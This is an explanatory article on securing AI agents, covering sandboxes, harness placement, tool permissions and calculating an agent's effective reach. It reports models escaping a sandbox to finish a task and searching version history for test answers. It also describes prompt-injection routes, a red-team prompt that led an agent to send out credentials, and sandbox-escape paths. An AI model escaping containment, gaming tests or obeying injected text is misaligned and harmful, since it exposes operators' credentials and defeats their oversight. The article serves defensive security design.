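# Containing AI agents: how security depends on who controls the harness and the tools

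## What a sandbox can and cannot promise

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, receives its requests, runs or forwards them, and returns the results. A tool is any function the model can request through the harness, from a shell command to a hosted service such as a calendar. Coding assistants work this way, as do general-purpose assistants that read a person's mail and book meetings.

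The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for what it does. Many operators run at least part of their agent in a sandbox, an execution environment in which something outside the running code (usually the operating system's kernel) enforces limits on files, processes and network connections. The aim is containment, which means limiting what the agent can do rather than influencing what it tends to do.

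United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* recommends that institutions evaluate the model and harness together, because many of an agent's risks arise where model output turns into outside action. A sandbox's protection is also limited there, because the model can act only through the programs that carry out its requests. Those programs determine what the agent can reach, and some of them may run outside the sandbox.

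### The path of a tool call

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails and to file a ticket about it in the company's issue tracker. The agent has two tools: a shell, which runs commands inside a sandbox, and a ticket-filing tool, which comes from an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting harnesses to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes such protocols as machine-readable contracts for finding and calling tools and for managing permissions. Such a contract specifies the form of a request but does not confine the program that answers it.

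*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the agent's loop as an algorithm, which the developer's request follows closely. The harness first assembles a system prompt from stored memory, the session so far and descriptions of the available tools. It adds the developer's message and sends the list of messages to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and its arguments. Because the call is only text, nothing has happened to any file or ticket yet. The harness parses the text, may check it against a set of rules, and calls the tool. When the tool finishes, the harness appends the result to the message list and sends the updated list to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it is done or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps.

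Here is the same path, marked with the program that acts at each step. It assumes that the harness runs on the host (the machine that runs the sandbox). Engineers disagree about whether the harness should run there.

| Step | Program that acts | Permissions it acts with |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the input | Harness | Those of the account that runs the harness |
| Produce a tool call | Model | None on the developer's machine; the output is text |
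| Parse and check the call | Harness | Those of the account that runs the harness |
| Run the failing test | Shell process in the sandbox | Only what the sandbox allows |
| File the ticket | MCP server on the host | Those of the server's account, plus its token for the tracker |
| Return the result to the model | Harness | Those of the account that runs the harness |

The model's output looks much the same whether it calls the shell or the ticket server, but the sandbox restricts only the shell. If a shell command tries to read a file that the sandbox hides, the attempt fails, whatever the model's reason for it. The ticket server runs outside the sandbox, so it can open any file that its own account can open and connect to any address that the host can reach. In general, a sandbox limits only the processes inside it, so a harness or tool outside it acts with its own authority, even when it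 acts at the model's request.

Shipping products divide in this way. IronClaw, an open-source agent that its makers designed for security, runs a tool inside a WebAssembly sandbox when the agent calls the tool directly but, as Pirch and colleagues report, not when the call goes through an MCP server. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar split in *How we contain Claude across products*. Its desktop agent for office work, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine, and the first version also ran local MCP servers there. Anthropic later moved those servers to the host because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it updated, and some had to talk to databases on the host anyway. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which ones to enable. That is a reasonable policy, but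 the virtual machine's guarantee does not cover those servers.

A second route out of the sandbox is the workspace, the set of files the agent is allowed to read and change. People and programs outside the sandbox usually work with the same files. If the agent edits a build script and the developer later runs it on the host, the agent's changes run with the developer's permissions. An agent's effective reach is therefore everything it can affect directly or through components that act on its requests or on files it wrote. To know whether an agent is contained, an operator has to measure this reach, and the sandbox's settings show only part of it.

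### Why the boundary has to follow the call

Computer scientists worked out most of this in the 1970s, when they worried about borrowed programs running on shared mainframes. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data on. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would ensure this. Lampson thought it quite impractical, because even opening a file means calling the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system. He replaced it with a rule of transitivity, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. The rule is needed because, as Lampson observed, confinement is a constraint that someone imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program, so it does not automatically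 extend to other programs that it calls.

In Lampson's terms, whatever runs in an agent's sandbox is the confined program, and every tool call that leaves the sandbox is a call to another program. To be consistent, the operator must either confine the ticket server as well or trust it. By trust, Lampson meant believing that a program will neither leak the customer's data itself nor help a confined program leak it. A well-written ticket server may meet the first condition but not the second, because it posts whatever text arrives in the request. If outsiders can read the tracker, the agent can leak private data by putting it in a ticket.

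Lampson's note also describes a limit on what any sandbox can promise about secrets. He required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next, a condition that an agent with long-term memory breaks by design. He divided the ways information can leak into storage that an outsider can read later, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels such as the program's effect on the speed of the whole system. He wrote that blocking covert channels completely may take so many resources that a customer who can tolerate some leakage would do better to limit how much information they carry. It is therefore easier to promise that an agent will not delete a file than that it will not reveal the file's contents.

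Someone still has to decide whether each request may go ahead. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, gave that job to a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised ones. The report sets three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- The system invokes it every time, without exception.
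- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The second requirement has a condition that is important for agents. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Anderson applied this to the HIS 635 mainframe and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. For input and output, though, the program called the supervisor, which worked on the user's behalf with the memory check switched off. Anderson called the supervisor in this role "in effect an extension of that user". The supervisor could not itself count as the reference monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to verify.

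An agent's counterpart to the reference monitor is the check between a tool call and its effect. The harness and every tool on the host now occupy the supervisor's position. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a process outside its sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive malicious prompt, or an approval from a tired user, can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Under Anderson's rider, the process is part of the security apparatus, and an operator should examine it as such.

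Many harnesses do worse on tampering. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the harness to the kernel and the tools to system calls. The comparison describes well what a harness should do, but real kernels have hardware to keep user programs away from them, while in many of the surveyed agents the model's output, tools, memory and file access all share one trust domain. All four agents in the case study (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level at which they processed input. NemoClaw makes up for much of this by running the whole agent inside a sandbox. The survey covers open, extensible agents like OpenClaw and excludes managed coding assistants because their boundaries are tighter, so its results do not apply to every product.

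A correct check can still enforce a list that grants too much. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated the remedy as the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, but the principle also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. In an agent, it applies to the permissions and credentials of each tool. The ticket server needs a token that can create tickets in one project, not one that can delete projects. The same paper's principle of fail-safe defaults supports using an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations, commands or tools and refuses everything else. A mistake in an allowlist usually blocks something legitimate, which people notice quickly,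 while a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through that normal use may never reveal.

A tool can do damage even if its operator is careful, its code is correct and not malicious, and there is a good reason for each of its permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this failure its name with a story that Hardy called nearly true, with inessential details changed. The timesharing company Tymshare had a compiler that recorded statistics about its own use. To let the compiler write the statistics file, the company gave it permission to write anywhere in its home directory, which also held the customers' billing file. One day a user asked the compiler to write its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing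 information.

Hardy concluded that the fault lay in the compiler's authority rather than in any single line of code. The compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. A tool outside the sandbox is in the same position, because it holds the operator's authority and receives names from the model, such as a file to attach, a record to update or an address to write to. If the developer's ticket server accepts a file path and opens it on the host, a request from inside the sandbox can obtain a file that the sandbox was meant to protect, even though the sandbox is working correctly. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The caller passes a capability for something it may already use, and a name alone grants no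 access. For the ticket server, this would mean accepting only files that the agent can already read.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic distinguishes three sources of damage by agents. The first is user misuse, in which the user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. It does not expect better models to remove this problem, because although they make fewer obvious errors, they are better at finding routes no one thought to forbid. The third source is an outside attacker, who may attack the harness and its servers by ordinary means or use prompt injection.

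Prompt injection is text that steers the model to serve an attacker. It reaches the model as data or as a request that a user pastes in. It works because the harness appends every tool result to the same list that holds the developer's instructions, and the model receives the whole list as one body of text. If the failing test prints a sentence phrased as an order, that sentence ends up in the list alongside the real request. Using a trusted tool does not help much. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes its malware checks and still loads a poisoned README file into the model's context.

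Developers train models to resist this, and they add classifiers, which are smaller models that screen inputs or proposed actions. These defenses work well but still fail some of the time. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves commands in place of the user, catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. If its misses were independent, an agent that attempted ten such actions would get at least one past it about 84% of the time. Human approval is no more reliable, since Claude Code's users accepted roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw and paid less attention as they saw more of them.

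Some attacks contain nothing for a classifier to detect. In February 2026 a member of Anthropic's internal red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, emailed an employee and persuaded them to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine set-up work, but one step was to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. The figure comes from one prompt in one exercise, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general. But the attack worked for a reason that applies beyond this exercise. Defences in the model rely on the user's intent as a guide, and here the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

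A limit on what an agent can do applies regardless of who is at fault. If the credentials never enter the sandbox, and no tool outside it will fetch them on request, then neither a careless user, a model with an inventive plan, nor an attacker with a poisoned file can expose them through the agent. The limit can have bugs, but engineers can find and fix them, whereas a classifier that works exactly as designed still misses some of what it is meant to catch.

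A sandbox offers little protection against harm done inside its boundary. Anthropic accepts that a compromised Claude in Cowork's virtual machine could still damage everything in the folder that the user shared with it. An agent with permission to write to a production database can write wrong values for any of the three reasons, and the sandbox will let them through because the operator allowed writing. Lampson distinguished confinement from the problem of a service failing to do its job properly, for which he knew of no general technical solution short of certifying the program. Training, classifiers and human review provide most of the defence against harm from permitted actions, which is a strong practical reason to permit few actions.

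## Listing who controls each part of the agent

An operator who wants to permit few actions first has to know which parts of the agent can act, and who controls them. That calls for an inventory. For each part, the operator answers five questions:

- Who wrote it?
- Who runs it?
- Who can change it after the operator has approved it?
- What authority does it hold, in files, network access and credentials?
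- Can the agent write anything that this part later reads?

The table below lists nine parts, with typical answers to the questions about later changes and the agent's own writing. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as at start-up or before a tool call.

| Part | Who can change it after approval | What the agent may be able to write that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
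| Model service | The vendor, by changing the model or its configuration | The whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies |
| Harness code | Whoever publishes its updates | The program's own files, if they are in a folder open to the agent |
| Harness settings and hooks | The user, an administrator, and often anyone who can add files to the project | Settings files in the workspace |
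| Program that starts the sandbox | Whoever edits the sandbox image or the list of shared folders | Saved files from which a later sandbox starts |
| Network proxy | Whoever edits its allowlist | Requests, and its settings if they are inside the sandbox |
| Credential store | Whoever can add a credential or widen one | Requests that cause it to release or use a credential |
| Each tool's code and host | The tool's publisher and the host's administrator | Arguments, and any workspace file the tool opens |
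| Data each tool returns | Anyone who can write to the source, such as a web page or a ticket | Records it created earlier through the same tool |
| Logs | Whoever runs the logging service | Log text, and the log files if they are in the workspace |

An operator's approval covers a part as it was when the operator reviewed it, but the part may change afterward. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, a guide to connecting an operator's own machine to OpenAI's hosted agents, gives a command that installs whatever OpenAI has most recently published under the release tag "alpha". An example in OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* loads skills (folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task) from the main branch of a code repository. Anyone who can merge changes into that branch can change what the agent later reads and runs. An operator who approves an exact version instead at least knows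 what the approval covers.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes eight harness components for developers to disclose. It says a specification should also record the model's version and configuration, because developers train models with particular harnesses. An operator who changes either the model or the harness is running a different agent.

Settings are harder to track because they are stored in several places. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an evaluation of software that finds unapproved agents on company computers, notes that harnesses usually declare their MCP servers in files in the user's profile, but that many also read a file inside the project. The detector reads only the profile, so it misses servers that a project declares. An inventory that covers only the profile would miss them too, and would not show that a colleague's commit can propose a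 new tool. As *Scanning the Harness* (2026) points out, products differ in which files they load and what permissions those files carry, so the operator also has to check how the particular harness treats each file.

To determine what the agent can write, the operator has to decide what counts as part of the agent. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines how a compiler can use source files that a coding agent must not see. It treats everything the harness drives as part of the agent, including the shell, every process that descends from the shell, and the hook scripts. This breadth is necessary because an agent that can edit the build recipe can have the build print a protected file, even if the harness refuses to open that file for the model. The operator can trust the recipe only while the agent cannot change it or the options passed to it.

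"Read-only" labels need the same scrutiny. Anthropic's *Security model* describes how customer-run sandboxes for Anthropic's hosted agents handle memory stores, which are collections of notes that persist between sessions. If the operator attaches a store as read-only, the built-in editing tools reject writes to it and no change goes back to Anthropic. However, shell commands can still alter the sandbox's local copy, and later tool calls in the same session read the altered version. The agent can therefore change notes that it will later read as established fact.

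The inventory lists each tool's code and the data it returns in separate rows because different people control them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar division with two graphs, one showing who has delegated authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it can go. A tool appears in the first graph as something the agent needs permission to use and in the second as a source of untrusted text.

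The inventory should record where each credential is and what it permits. OpenAI acknowledges that code written by the agent can read the key that connects a self-hosted sandbox, but limits that key to connecting environments. Exposing a general account key would be far worse, so Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* tells operators to keep their Claude API key off the machine that runs the agent's tool calls.

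Logs should have their own row because an operator will need them when another row turns out to be wrong. Red Hat, which sells infrastructure for running agents, argues that a sandbox can produce a more trustworthy record of an agent's actions than the program running the agent's loop, which would be reporting on itself. This is true only if neither the agent nor that program can edit the sandbox's record.

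### Four common arrangements

Who controls each part often depends on how the operator obtained the agent. An operator can build a harness, perhaps with a vendor's library such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, and run it with its own sandbox. It can install a vendor's finished harness, such as Claude Code, on its own machines. It can also use a harness that the vendor hosts, and either supply the sandbox or let the vendor supply it. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API offer both sandbox options.

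| Part | Own harness, own sandbox | Vendor's harness on the operator's machine | Vendor-hosted harness, operator's sandbox | Everything hosted by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Usually a vendor | Usually a vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Harness code | Operator, often with a vendor's library | Vendor writes it; operator runs it | Vendor writes and runs it | Vendor writes and runs it |
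| Settings and hooks | Operator | User, administrator and project files | Operator chooses; vendor's service applies them | Operator chooses; vendor's service applies them |
| Starting the sandbox | Operator | Vendor's harness, or the operator's own wrapper | Operator | Vendor |
| Network limits | Operator | Harness settings and the operator's firewall | Operator for the sandbox; vendor for the harness's own calls | Operator chooses; vendor enforces |
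| Credentials | Operator | Often the user's own logins | Divided between operator and vendor | Vendor's vault, plus any the operator's own tools use |
| Tool code and host | Operator's choice for each tool | User's machine and remote services | Operator's sandbox and remote services | Vendor's sandbox, remote services and the operator's application |
| Logs | Operator | Mostly the operator's machine | Vendor keeps the session; operator's worker also handles its content | Vendor, plus the operator's application records |

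The table leaves out the data that tools return because, in all four arrangements, it comes from whoever can write to the source. Each column is a generalisation. For example, Anthropic offers a way to run the whole Managed Agents service on the customer's infrastructure, so that the vendor writes the harness but the operator runs it. The inventory therefore records who writes each part separately from who runs it.

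When the operator runs its own harness, it can keep the harness's records and credentials away from the code that the model writes. OpenAI describes the harness as the place for approvals, audit logs and recovery data, while the sandbox holds only narrow credentials and the files for the job. The operator controls this division but also has to maintain it. Installing the vendor's harness on a laptop is simpler, but often gives the agent more access. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. Unless the operator adds a limit, the entry in the authority column for such an agent is the user's entire account.

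When Anthropic hosts the harness and the customer runs the sandbox, Anthropic does not inspect the sandbox image. The customer must limit outgoing traffic, choose which folders to share, and isolate tools from one another inside the sandbox. OpenAI warns that agents using the same environment can reach the same files and credentials. One agent can therefore leave a file for another to act on, even if neither can call the other.

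OpenAI's *Architecture* explains that the hosted harness can call remote MCP tools directly. Those calls start on OpenAI's side, so they do not pass through a firewall around the operator's sandbox. Anthropic also separates where the agent's code runs from how its service reaches MCP servers. Customers who want calls to a particular MCP server to start inside their own boundary can have their worker (the program that fetches tool calls and runs them locally) offer that server as a custom tool.

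Even the fully hosted arrangement can leave something for the operator to contain. OpenAI's harness may call a function tool, which the customer's own application runs before returning the result. That application is outside OpenAI's sandbox and acts with whatever authority the customer gave it. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a sandbox with no ambient credentials, meaning none that are available to any program running inside. Google's service sends the tokens for MCP servers only to the servers named in the configuration. This keeps the tokens out of the sandbox, but the agent can still use the access they give by sending requests to those servers.

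A hosted harness also changes on the vendor's schedule. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes how the company added context resets to its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish when it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets became unnecessary overhead. Anthropic presents such continual tuning as a benefit of the service. For the inventory, it means that the vendor can change the harness code after approval, even if the customer keeps its own settings fixed.

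### Calculating effective reach

An inventory lists the parts one by one, but an agent can combine them. Accounting for this requires the distinction between permission and authority that Miller and Shapiro draw in *Paradigm Regained*, a study of access control. A program's permissions are the actions it may take on things it can access directly. Its authority also includes effects it can cause through other programs. If Bob cannot open a file but Alice can, and Alice will send him copies, Bob has authority to read the file without permission to open it.

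Effective reach estimates this combined authority with a graph:

1. Make a point for the agent and one for each component that can act.
2. Draw an arrow, called an edge, from A to B if A can make B act or can write something that B later acts on.
3. Follow the edges from the agent and list every component they lead to, however many steps away.
4. Take the union of the resources that those components can use, counting each resource once.

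In symbols, let R be the set of components reachable from the agent, including the agent itself, and let P(c) be the resources that component c can use directly. Then:

effective reach = ⋃ P(c), for every c in R

The inventory supplies both inputs. The question about authority gives P(c), and the question about what the agent can write helps to find the edges. The operator must repeat the second question for every component the agent reaches, because the shell or a tool may be able to write to places that the model's built-in editor cannot.

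This is a worst-case illustration, since real edges carry restrictions. An edge to a ticket server may permit the agent only to create a ticket, yet the calculation gives the agent everything the server could do. Miller and Shapiro explain that an analysis based only on the arrangement of permissions implicitly treats every program as hostile. Such an analysis can reliably show that something is out of reach, but otherwise shows only that it may be within reach. An operator can get a tighter answer by taking a component's behaviour into account. If a server accepts only one kind of request, the operator can include that limit in the analysis, but then relies on the server to enforce it.

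*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) places a similar limit on its graph analysis. A positive result identifies a configuration to review but does not prove that any complete route exists. A negative result is only as reliable as the list of edges. If the operator forgot a background program that reads the workspace, the graph will omit whatever that program can do. Miller and Shapiro also leave out covert channels, so a graph of this kind cannot rule out the leaks that concerned Lampson.

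### A build-repair agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix failures in its builds, which turn source code into working programs. The model requests shell commands, which run in a sandbox. The shell downloads software packages through a package proxy outside the sandbox, which connects to approved package collections. The agent can also call a code-hosting tool on a separate server to read code and propose changes. A developer also has the same workspace open in an editor on the host, where a plug-in reads the project's settings and runs the programs listed there.

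| Component | Edge that leads to it | Resources it can use | New resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell in the sandbox | The agent calls it | Workspace, build cache | 2 |
| Package proxy | The shell sends it requests | Public package index, company package registry | 2 |
| Code-hosting tool | The agent calls it | Ten code repositories | 10 |
| Editor plug-in on the host | The shell can write settings that it acts on | Workspace, developer's documents, browser profile, cloud account, internal network | 4 |

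The plug-in can use five resources, but one of them, the workspace, is already counted. The agent's effective reach is therefore 2 + 2 + 10 + 4 = 18 resources. Someone who looked only at the sandbox's folder and network settings would see the workspace, the cache and a connection to the proxy, but not the repositories or the developer's cloud account.

Researchers have found many edges like the one to the plug-in. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports boundary failures in four popular coding tools. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later used. The researchers' employer, Pillar Security, sells monitoring for this problem, but vendors have confirmed and fixed most of the cases.

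The company now considers two changes. It could remove the edge to the plug-in by making the project's editor settings read-only in the sandbox and checking that the plug-in doesn't act on anything else the agent can write. Or it could leave every edge in place and replace the code-hosting tool's token with one that works only for the repository under repair.

| Version | Components reached | Resources in reach |
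|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 18 |
| Without the edge to the plug-in | 3 | 14 |
| With a token for one repository | 4 | 9 |
| With both changes | 3 | 5 |

Removing the edge ends the agent's access to four resources, and narrowing the token ends its access to nine. With both changes, the agent can still reach the workspace, the build cache, the two package collections and one repository, which is close to what the job requires.

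The larger reduction may not be the more urgent one. The count gives a build cache the same weight as a cloud account, and a company might reasonably protect its cloud account before nine repositories of minor code. The count also doesn't distinguish reading from writing. If the package proxy can publish to the company's registry as well as download from it, the agent may be able to affect every project that uses those packages, and the count of 5 would not reflect this. To decide what to protect first, the operator should list the permitted operations beside each resource and rank the resources by the harm those operations could do.

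Removing an edge requires closing every route that serves the same purpose. In the version with both changes, the agent can still use the code-hosting tool to put altered editor settings on a branch of the one repository. If the developer then opens that branch in the same editor, the plug-in still acts on the agent's settings. This route adds an edge from the code-hosting tool to the plug-in and raises the reach from 5 back to 9.

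Real products show the same pattern. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and identified which participants could cause each one. OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor, but the agent still has a shell and can delegate to other agents. It could cause the same 537 outcomes as in the unrestricted Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and only 76 outcomes were possible, compared with 552 in the other modes. These figures count how many of the outcomes the researchers chose to list are possible in each configuration, not how often an agent would cause them.

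Approval steps shortened the list much less. In Codex, 597 of the outcomes were possible in the two modes with a reviewer, compared with 599 with Full Access. However, 279 of the 597 needed a second participant, either the user or a reviewing model, while with Full Access the agent could cause all 599 alone. The second participant may well stop a harmful request. But as long as someone can grant the approval, the edge stays in the graph, and the worst-case count should include every outcome reachable through it.

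## Deciding where the harness runs

Once an operator knows who controls each part of an agent, the operator must decide where to run the harness. It can run inside the sandbox, next to the code that the model writes, or outside, sending commands in and reading the results. The choice determines which files, credentials and network connections the harness shares with that code, which affects the agent's effective reach. Engineers disagree about where the harness should run, and companies have moved harnesses both into and out of the sandbox.

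### Both designs, step by step

With the agent's loop inside the sandbox, a task runs like this:

1. The operator builds a sandbox image (a template for the sandbox's files) that includes the harness.
2. The operator's application starts a sandbox from the image and sends the user's request into it over the network.
3. The harness sends the conversation to the model service, so this traffic has to leave the sandbox.
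4. The model returns a tool call, and the harness runs it as another process in the same sandbox.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the model has finished.

With the loop outside, the order is different:

1. The harness runs on a server that belongs to the operator or a vendor, and sends the conversation to the model from there.
2. If the model requests a shell command, the harness sends the command to a sandbox, creating one first if necessary.
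3. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output as text.
4. If the model requests something that needs no sandbox, such as a database search, the harness does it directly or forwards the request to another service.
5. The harness adds each result to the conversation and calls the model again.

*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) calls the first design "agent in sandbox" and the second "sandbox as tool". The second does not need a remote server. When a developer turns on Claude Code's built-in sandbox, the harness runs on the laptop as an ordinary program and only the shell commands run in the sandbox. If the developer starts Claude Code within a container instead, both the harness and its commands run inside the container.

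### Why Anthropic and OpenAI separated the loop

Anthropic's Managed Agents service originally kept the harness, the session log and the generated code in a single container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives several reasons for separating them. If the container failed, the session was lost. If a session hung, engineers could not tell from outside whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a lost network packet or a dead container. To find out, they had to open a shell in the container, which often held a customer's data, so in practice they could not debug the problem.

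Code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens stored there, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic could have given the tokens fewer permissions, but this would have meant assuming there are things Claude can't do with a limited token, and such assumptions become less safe as models improve. Instead, the company chose to keep the tokens where generated code can't reach them, for instance in a vault outside the sandbox.

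The harness now uses the container like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text. If the container fails, the harness gets an error, passes it to Claude, and can build a new container from a standard recipe. The harness can also be replaced, because it writes each event to a log stored elsewhere. After a crash, a new copy can read the log and continue from the last event.

OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) recommends the same separation and tells developers to assume that attackers will try prompt injection and data theft. Recovery from a log restores the conversation but not the files in a lost sandbox, so OpenAI's library can also save a snapshot of the workspace and start a fresh sandbox from it. But a snapshot keeps whatever the agent wrote, so restoring one after an attack may also restore the attacker's changes.

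Anthropic reports that time to first token fell by roughly 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile, the level that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed. Time to first token is how long a session waits between accepting work and producing the first piece of the model's output. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start and copy the code repository, even if it would never run a command. Now the model can start at once, and the harness creates a container only when it needs one. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for how often attackers could obtain a credential before and after the change, so the security case rests on reasoning about where the credentials are.

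Running the harness outside the sandbox also slows the agent, because every command crosses a network. Chase considers this the main drawback for agents that run many small commands. Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* puts the delay at about 10 milliseconds per call within one data centre, which is negligible for most tasks. Rivet makes software for running harnesses this way, so operators should measure the delay on their own systems.

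Running the harness outside the sandbox also lets the operator give tools different privileges. Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, whom Chase quotes, points out that with the harness inside, no part of the agent can have more privileges than its shell. If an agent has a tool for fetching web pages, for example, the harness needs network access, and generated code in the same sandbox gets that access too. With the harness outside, the operator can let the fetching tool reach the web and give the shell no network access. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) makes a similar point about credentials. A shared sandbox protects the operator's other systems from the agent, but it doesn't protect the harness from the code that the agent generates.

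### Protecting secrets with the loop inside

A system can protect credentials and recover from crashes with the loop inside the sandbox. Browser Use, a company that runs millions of web-browsing agents, first ran the loop outside the sandbox and later moved it inside. In *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure*, Cundric (2026) explains that the loop had shared servers with the company's public API. Releasing a new version killed every running agent, and an agent that used a lot of memory slowed the API down. Cundric had no complaint about the earlier design's security.

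Browser Use now runs each whole agent in a small virtual machine. The machine receives only a session token, a session ID and the address of a control plane, a service outside the machine that holds the credentials and the conversation history. For each model call, the harness sends the control plane only the new messages. The control plane adds the stored history, calls the model with the real key and enforces a spending limit. If the machine fails, another can continue the conversation. This design adds a network step to every operation and requires deploying three services instead of one. Six months later, Cundric reported in *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that the company had kept the design but changed the infrastructure beneath it.

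This design doesn't solve the problem Campos raised, because the harness and the generated code still share a machine. Browser Use deletes the session token from the environment before any agent code runs, and the token is useless outside the machine's private network. But if generated code obtained the token, the control plane would have no obvious way to distinguish the code's requests from the harness's. An operator with this design should therefore assume that generated code can do anything the control plane permits the session to do.

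### When the operator doesn't trust the harness

One reason to run the loop inside the sandbox is convenience. Most coding agents look for their skills and notes in a local filesystem, which a sandbox provides, so an operator can install such an agent there and run it unchanged. By contrast, Rivet says that Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode do not natively support a loop that sends all its tool calls to a separate sandbox. Chase adds that with the loop inside, production closely matches what developers run on their own machines. OpenAI says this arrangement can be convenient for prototypes but puts the harness and generated code within the same boundary.

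The other part is security. A harness outside the sandbox has whatever access its account on the host has, which is a problem if the operator has no reason to trust it. A commenter called zmmmmm made this argument in *The agent harness belongs outside the sandbox*, a Hacker News discussion of an essay by Andrea Luzzardi. The commenter trusted harnesses barely more than models, because harnesses change so quickly. If some model output can make the harness do something the model can't do itself, the operator should assume that the model will learn to produce that output.

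Luzzardi's company, Mendral, runs an agent that monitors its customers' software builds and proposes fixes. The agent's harness runs on Mendral's own servers. Luzzardi replied on Hacker News that the essay was about harnesses that a company builds, not ones that it installs. Luzzardi trusts Mendral's harness as much as its API server, since both handle untrusted input, from the model and the internet respectively. The harness also can't run commands on its own machine, because Mendral never gave it that ability.

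This is a good answer for local commands, since no output can trigger a function that doesn't exist. It is weaker for the functions that do exist. Mendral's harness holds user tokens and has access to a database, and it uses them at the model's request. Luzzardi says each such request passes the same permission checks as a request to the API, so the security of these functions depends on those checks. An outside harness is safest when it has few functions and checks each request against what the user may do.

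Even a careful builder can get such checks wrong. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes 30 decisions that go into a harness, with rules to test for each, and applies the resulting checklist to Joshi's own desktop harness, Crewroom. Of the nine items about permissions, three passed, four failed and two were not tested. The failed items included interpreting shell commands exactly before approving them and hiding login details from every tool. An item failed if any tested part of it failed, and this is one person's assessment of one harness.

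The commenter zmmmmm proposed taking these decisions away from the harness. Something outside the sandbox has to create it, and zmmmmm wanted that to be a dedicated security layer, comparable to a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). The layer would authorise access according to a policy and refer some decisions to a person.

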